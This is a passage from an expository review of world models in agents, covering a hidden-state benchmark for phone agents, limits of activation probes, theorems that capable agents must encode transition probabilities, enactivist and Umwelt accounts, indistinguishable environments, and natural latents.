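| Full history as well | 2 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| True hidden state as well | 85 | 100 | 84 | 95 |
| Hidden state inferred from the history as well | 80 | 85 | 71.5 | 81 |

The zeros in the top row follow from the benchmark's design. A model that receives identical inputs for both histories makes the same prediction for both, but the correct results differ. If the two histories are equally likely and each always leads to the same result, the model's average log loss is at least one bit.

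The full-history row is more informative, because the history usually determines the answer, yet the model made little use of it outside the clipboard tasks. The other model, gWorld-8B, had similar difficulty. However, both models had learned to predict from single screens, and the experiment did not retrain them, so their scores do not show what a network could learn if it received histories from the start.

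For the bottom row, a separate two-billion-parameter network inferred the hidden state. It was trained on examples labelled with the true state, and it recovered the state exactly in 88.6% of histories. A fixed program then worked out what the state implied for the chosen action and passed this to the screen model. Much of the improvement therefore came from outside the screen model, but the result shows that a network can extract the necessary distinctions from a history when it is trained directly to do so.

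The benefit was smaller on AndroidWorld, a general benchmark of phone tasks. Adding the inferred state raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5.4 from 58.6% to 60.3%, and that of a smaller agent from 44.8% to 47.4%. The smaller agent completed three more tasks and failed none that it had completed before. AndroidWorld does not focus on hidden state, so many of its tasks may not have needed the extra information.

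### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers fit to a network's activations to recover some fact about the world. Shai and colleagues' regression is a probe. Whether a successful probe reveals a "world model" depends on what the term means, and Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it is still loosely defined.

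Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition. A network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the state of some simplified version of the world. They add conditions that exclude trivial cases:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers the state from the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function recovers the state from the network's output.
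- It is *causal* if the state that the activations represent determines at least some aspect of the output.

The condition on the input matters because data often contain more information than is apparent. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings from one sensor are usually enough to determine the state of a smooth system with n dimensions. Finding that state in a network's activations may therefore show only that the network has not discarded its input. As one check, Li and colleagues suggest fitting the same probe to a random function of the input. The poor fit early in training provides a similar check in the transformer experiments.

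Mess3 nearly fails the condition on the output, because its next-token predictions almost determine the beliefs. The process with two random bits and a third that depends on whether they match is better evidence. Many of its beliefs give the same next-token prediction, so you can't tell from the output which of them the network holds.

To test the causal condition, researchers change the activations and see how the network's output changes. Li and colleagues describe a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1.

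Li and colleagues' definition concerns only the representation of states, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could therefore satisfy all three conditions and still predict the next state incorrectly. In terms of partitions, the definition requires that certain states be kept apart, but not that the present class and the action determine the next class.

A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Vakalis separates three questions that a single probe score can conflate: whether the training data and targets make a variable identifiable (*reachability*), whether a fixed probe can recover it from the trained latent state (*admission*), and which source of information the network uses for it (*assignment*). If a variable can't be identified from the data, the network needs new data to learn it, but if the network just doesn't use the variable, it may need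 a different loss.

In Vakalis's experiments, a recurrent model could get information about a hidden variable from how its observations changed over time. A linear probe of this source gave an R² slightly below zero, but the source improved the model's predictions by about 0.015 nats (0.02 bits) per token, so the model was using something the probe didn't detect. In another experiment, the model met its training target using one part of its latent state, so a probe of the other part missed the relevant variables.

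Chance also affects whether a probe detects a variable. Vakalis trained 20 networks with the same architecture, data and schedule, in a setting where the probe was just beginning to detect a variable. None of the networks had passed the probe's threshold after 4,000 steps, but nine had after 16,000. A study that probed only one network at that point could have reported either result.

### Whether capable agents must contain a world model

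*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that any agent that reliably achieves a wide range of long-term goals must contain a world model, defined as an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent doesn't need an internal model because it can use the world itself as its model.

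The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps in order, including alternatives such as "do this or that".
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

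In the proof, the agent's choices serve as bets. Suppose a door opens with probability p = 0.3 each time someone pushes it. We let the agent choose between two goals. It can press a red button and then try to get *at most* k openings in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then try to get *more than* k. The agent's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
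|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

An optimal agent switches from blue to red between k = 2 and k = 3, so p must be near 0.3. With 100 pushes, it would switch between k = 29 and k = 30. An agent that only has to do half as well as possible (δ = 0.5) could choose either button when k is 2 or 3, but it would still have to choose blue when k is 1 and red when k is 4.

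By repeating this for every transition, we can reconstruct the whole table of probabilities from the agent's behaviour. If p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues' bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.09 when n is 101, and at most 0.009 when n is 10,001. The error can still be large relative to a very small p, so the agent may know little about rare transitions.

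The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If such an agent prefers one action to another, we learn only that the preferred action is at least as likely to produce the desired state. The two probabilities could be 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues proved that these choices set no useful limits on the probabilities themselves.

They also tested the method on simulated agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

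One objection to saying that an agent "contains" a world model is that accurate behaviour is not enough to show this. Li and colleagues argue that a program could perfectly predict the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. A large enough table of first actions would likewise pass every test in Richens and colleagues' proof. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

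Richens and colleagues argue that a supervised probe may leave it unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. They also argue that tests which alter the activations come close to assuming what they are meant to show, since a network that responds correctly to such changes must already have a causal model. But they accept that a probe might find knowledge their method misses, for instance if an agent has learned an accurate model but plans badly with it.

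The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, which is its main limitation for determining which distinctions an agent must draw. The agent's sensor already distinguishes every state, so the proof concerns how well the agent knows the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an equally flexible agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with limited sensors and agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be less than 1/2, because an agent can do at least half as well as possible even if its choices reveal nothing about p. For example, an agent that flips a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons succeeds half the time whatever p is.

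Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. We can ask such an agent to choose between one opening on the next push and s failures in a row. If the probability p of an opening is 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have probability 0.240, so an optimal agent chooses the failures when s is 3 and the opening when s is 4. From these two choices alone, we can infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

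If the sensor in the corridor always gives the same reading, the minimal sufficient partition has a single class. Yet under the theorem's extension to limited sensors, a capable agent's behaviour still reveals how the cells are connected. This is possible because the theorem's goals refer to hidden states, such as "reach cell 2", and someone outside the world judges whether the agent has succeeded, so the agent can meet a goal without ever finding out that it has.

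In the proof, the agent doesn't have to work out where it is. After its first bet, it moves at random until it has tried the transition often enough. This carries no penalty because the goals have no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less. Cifuentes agrees that an optimal agent need not know the underlying world if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Which transitions one could recover from its behaviour in that case remains an open problem.

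## Whether the partition describes the world or the agent

A minimal sufficient partition depends on both the agent and the world. In the smell corridor, the left–right body and the turning body need different partitions, although the place and the sensor are the same, which suggests that the partition describes the agent. But the partition also changes if we keep the turning body and alter the corridor so that only cell 2 smells. The body then has to distinguish all ten of its world states instead of five classes. After four steps forward, it smells the end only if it started facing right, which reveals its heading, and the number of steps to the right before it smells the end reveals its cell. The disagreement is about what to conclude from the partition's dependence on both.

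### The enactivist reading

Weinstein and colleagues base their theory on five enactivist principles:

- The brain, the body and the environment form one system, and none of them makes sense in isolation.
- The brain does not hold states with content, such as descriptions of objects. An organism's history of interactions explains what it does now.
- The structures that matter for cognition emerge when an agent and its environment interact.
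- Agents differ in their skills and in how well they fit their environments.
- Perceiving is more than sensing, because it takes skilled activity.

On this view, the classes come from the interaction between a body and a place. Weinstein and colleagues accept that the world exists objectively, but they add that the agent "brings it about", in the sense that how it moves and senses determines which differences matter.

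The classes can also depend on what matters to the agent, because the partition to be refined need not come from a sensor. It could separate safety from danger, or ripe fruit from unripe. Weinstein and colleagues mention the theory that primates see red because it helps them find ripe fruit. Without colour vision, an animal might learn that a fruit was unripe only by getting a stomach ache. They offer this as a loose illustration, since real colour vision is neither strictly sufficient nor strictly minimal.

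Weinstein and colleagues also stress that sufficiency is true "only as a statement made about the system from outside". The condition compares two world states that look alike, and the agent never sees them side by side, so its sensor can be sufficient without the agent having any beliefs about the world. A sufficient sensor's readings are reliable signs of later readings, and Weinstein and colleagues see this as a way for meaning to arise without any description of the world.

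### Whether tracking a class means representing it

One objection is that an agent represents the classes if it keeps track of them. Suppose the left–right body has a memory with five states, one for each cell, and updates it correctly after every move. If someone lifts the agent from cell 0 to cell 1, its memory stays in the state that goes with cell 0, and so is wrong. It is hard to call this an error without treating the memory state as standing for a cell.

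Weinstein and colleagues describe such a match as co-occurrence, not representation. They compare it with an enactivist interpretation of place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. On their account, the agent that was lifted has no false belief. A later sensation breaks the earlier pattern, and they call this break a primitive form of surprise.

They adopt a strong anti-representational position as an axiom and ask what mathematics would fit it, but they explicitly take no side in the debate about representation and do not claim to have refuted the objection. They also limit the theory to "basic minds" and note that most forms of enactivism leave room for representations elsewhere. The uniqueness theorem is therefore not evidence for enactivism. Its proof does not use the axiom, so someone who believes in representations can accept every step.

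*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* argues the point more directly. Weinstein and colleagues call a theory representational if it relies on a *semantic function*, which assigns internal states a meaning in the outside world. They consider such functions arbitrary, like the link between a word and the thing it names. They discuss the counterargument that elaborate representations might help an agent act efficiently, and reply that such representations might still be unnecessary and that an internal structure can resemble the environment without representing it.

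The claim about arbitrariness fits the corridor poorly. Only one pairing of the five memory states with the five cells gives both actions matching effects. Cell 2 is the only cell that "right" leaves unchanged, so it must go with the only memory state that "right" leaves unchanged, and the moves then determine the other pairs. The point about resemblance is stronger, because a pairing can exist even if the agent never uses it. The remaining dispute is whether representation requires anything beyond a match that the agent keeps up to date and acts on.

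### What an observer can distinguish and what the agent can

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the aspects of the world that affect an animal and that the animal can affect. Ay and Löhr (2015) defined this mathematically for noisy worlds in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*.

The basic concept is a *distinction*, which is a set of world states such that knowing the present state's class is enough to tell whether the state is in the set. Each class is a distinction, and so is "A or B" for any two classes A and B. A family of distinctions must contain the empty set, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of them, which makes it a σ-algebra. With finitely many classes, the family carries the same information as the partition, but in an infinite world it can carry more.

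Ay and Löhr define two families:

- **The observer's family** starts with the distinctions that the sensor makes directly. For each set B already in the family and each action, it also separates states from which the action leads into B with different probabilities. Repeating this step gives the smallest family that needs no further additions. The construction is partition refinement with probabilities, and it requires knowledge of how the world works.
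- **The agent's family** uses only actions and sensations. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for all the sensor readings that follow. Differences between these probabilities generate the family.

They proved that the observer's family contains all of the agent's distinctions. It can also contain distinctions the agent doesn't draw, as in their example of an agent that only watches a five-state world.

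| State | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

Starting from state 1, 4 or 5, the readings look like fair coin flips. The agent's classes are therefore {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. The observer also separates state 1 from states 4 and 5, because only state 1 can lead to 2 or 3. This gives the classes {1}, {2}, {3} and {4, 5}.

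The two families differ only if the world's transitions are random. When transitions are deterministic, grouping the states that no sequence of actions can distinguish gives a sufficient partition, so the agent's family meets the observer's requirement.

Ay and Löhr also show how to remove the difference by simplifying the world. We choose one state from each of the agent's classes and make every other state in the class behave as it does. If we choose state 4 from {1, 4, 5}, then state 1 leads to 4 instead of to 2 or 3. The probabilities of the sensor readings stay the same from every starting state and for every sequence of actions, so the probabilities of the agent's memory and behaviour do too. An observer, however, would see the change in where state 1 leads.

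They proved that this simplification is possible under two conditions:

- the world is *compact* (a region of ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges);
- the probabilities of the sensor readings and the effects of each action vary continuously with the world state.

Every finite world meets both conditions. In an infinite world, the conditions ensure that the representatives can be chosen so that all the probabilities are well defined. If the world is not compact, a simplification still exists, but only in a weaker technical sense.

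Ay and Löhr identify the Umwelt with the agent's family, because the agent has no access to the world's rules. This family describes what an agent could learn if it knew the exact probabilities for every course of action, so a real agent may know much less. An agent that only watches can have a rich Umwelt, but one that acts without sensing anything has none, even if an outsider can see what its actions do.

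### Worlds that no sensing can tell apart

A robot moves through identical rooms, each with a door on the left and a door on the right. If it can only walk through the doors, it has the same sensations whether the rooms form a ring of three, a ring of six or an endless row. *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* (Weinstein and LaValle, 2024) calls two environments indistinguishable if every sequence of motor commands gives the same sensor readings in both.

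Weinstein and LaValle explain many cases of indistinguishable environments by *covering maps*. A covering map can send many places to the same place, but it preserves each place's immediate surroundings. For example, winding an endless row of rooms around a ring sends each room in the row to a room in the ring, and its neighbours to that room's neighbours. Weinstein and LaValle proved that, under very general conditions, a covering map between two environments makes them indistinguishable. Two environments that share a covering are also indistinguishable. For example, a ring of twelve rooms covers both a ring of six and a ring of four, although the ring of six does not cover the ring of four. Environments can also be indistinguishable for other reasons. They are indistinguishable exactly when there is a bisimulation between them.

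Roboticists call this problem *loop closure*. A robot that is making a map has to recognise when it has returned to an earlier place. The robot with the gap sensor can find shortest paths in a room without pillars, but if there is a pillar, it may go round it and keep adding regions to its tree as if they were new. It can avoid this by dropping pebbles that it will recognise later. Virtual reality systems use the same ambiguity in *redirected walking*, which makes people walk in circles while they believe they are walking straight.

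In an extreme case, a body moves up, down, left and right in a two-by-two grid and senses nothing. Weinstein and colleagues point out that this grid is bisimilar to an infinite tree in which every sequence of moves leads to a new state. The agent can't find out whether it is in a grid, or in any environment at all.

A minimal sufficient partition can't settle these questions either. Suppose the rooms are red, green and blue, in a repeating order. The ring of three, the ring of six and the endless row then all have three classes and the same quotient. Indistinguishable deterministic worlds always have the same quotient, as long as the agent can reach every state. This is because the quotient depends only on which sensation follows each sequence of actions, and these sensations are the same in all of the worlds. The quotient therefore describes only what the worlds have in common.

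### When an internal system mirrors the world

The internal model principle of Weinstein and colleagues shows how much of a deterministic world an agent could reconstruct without an outside view. The construction starts with the tree of all action sequences from one starting point and labels each sequence with the sensation at its end. It then finds the coarsest sufficient partition of the tree that separates sequences with different labels.

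If the left–right body starts in cell 0, the sequences "right" and "right, left, right" both lead to cell 1. Any continuation gives the same sensations after either sequence, so the two belong to the same class. Grouping sequences this way reduces the infinite tree to five classes, connected exactly as the five cells are, although the construction never refers to cells.

Weinstein and colleagues proved that this procedure always gives an exact copy of the world's quotient, as long as some sequence of actions leads from any world state to any other. The result is a copy of the *whole* world if the minimal sufficient partition of the world keeps every state separate. They also proved that this happens if two further conditions hold:

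- some sensation occurs in exactly one world state;
- no action takes two different states to a third.

The left–right body meets the last condition. Moving right takes both cell 1 and cell 2 to cell 2, but cell 2 is one of the pair, not a third state. With a smell at both ends, no sensation occurs in only one cell, but the copy is still complete because this body has to distinguish all five cells. For the turning body in the same corridor, the copy has only five of the ten possible states.

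Recognising a single state can therefore be enough to work out the structure of a large world. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm has three joints that turn in small steps, and a sensor that recognises just one posture can be enough to reconstruct how all the postures are connected. Weinstein and colleagues relate this result to the free-energy principle, the proposal that living systems act and learn so as to keep surprise low. In their version, the system removes all surprise and, as a result, matches its environment.

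There are two obstacles to using this result. The procedure requires the outcomes of infinitely many sequences of actions, all from the same starting state, and Weinstein and colleagues acknowledge that it is not computationally feasible. The robot also can't verify that its copy is complete, because it can tell that its own internal system has no redundant states but not that the world has none. If its system had three states, it could never tell whether that system was an exact copy of the ring of three coloured rooms or only a summary of the ring of six.

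### Summaries that many observers share

John Wentworth's idea of *natural abstractions* emphasizes the world more. Most details of a thing make no difference far away, so distant observers may all form the same few summaries of it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a formal version in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

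The answer uses two properties of a hidden variable:

- It *mediates* if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. The unknown bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls.
- It is *redundant* if X₁ alone determines its value and X₂ alone does too. The colour of a bicycle is redundant if any small patch of a photograph of it reveals the colour.

A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

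Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables mediate between X₁ and X₂. They prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, then Bob's variable must determine it too, because a mediator carries all the information they share. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially mediates. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of each observation alone. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

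An exact natural latent between X₁ and X₂ gives the minimal sufficient partition of the values of X₁, which is the coarsest partition that preserves all predictions of X₂. The latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it contains all the information that X₁ carries about X₂. Merging two of the latent's values would always lose some of this information, because X₂ determines which value the latent takes. The same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged. In the even process, for example, the whole past and the whole future each determine the causal state, so the causal state is a natural latent between them.

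Causal states always exist, but natural latents may not. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two readings of the same hidden bit, each wrong 10% of the time. The bit mediates between them, but neither reading determines it, and no exact natural latent exists. One reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. If each observation is instead a batch of three readings, the uncertainty falls to 0.138 bits, and larger batches bring the bit as close to being a natural latent as we like.

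An objection to calling these summaries natural is that they still depend on the observer, who decides what to observe and how to divide it up. Suppose two rooms share a heating system, and each has a thermometer and a lamp that someone switches on or off at random. If X₁ is everything in one room and X₂ is everything in the other, the shared temperature is a natural latent. If X₁ is instead both thermometers and X₂ is both lamps, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant.

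Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not remove this dependence, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations and on at least one way of dividing them. The guarantee holds even if they disagree about everything else, including further observations. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn new words from only a few examples, which suggests that people share most of their concepts before they learn the words. This is good evidence that people's concepts converge, but people also have similar bodies and senses, so an enactivist would expect this convergence too.

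### What the uniqueness theorem decides

Once the world states, the actions and the sensor map are fixed, a deterministic world has exactly one minimal sufficient partition. This partition is relative to a body but not subjective, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or an observer's choice of names. The uniqueness theorem can't show that one body's partition is more faithful to the world than another's, because it takes the states, actions and sensor map as given. It also applies whether or not any agent has a memory that matches the classes.

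The enactivist reading and natural abstractions are largely compatible. Weinstein and colleagues compare agents with different actions, while Wentworth and Lorell compare agents with different explanations of the same observations. The disagreement is about how much the distinctions one body needs overlap with those another needs. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover this question because it applies to one body at a time.

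In the corridor, the left–right body has to know its cell x, and the turning body has to know p, its position relative to the direction it faces. The only information x and p share is the distance from the middle of the corridor. This distance determines whether the agent smells anything now, but it isn't enough for either body to predict its next sensation. One step from the middle, the next move can lead to the smell or back to the middle. To know which, the left–right body needs to know which side it is on, and the turning body needs to know whether it is facing outwards.
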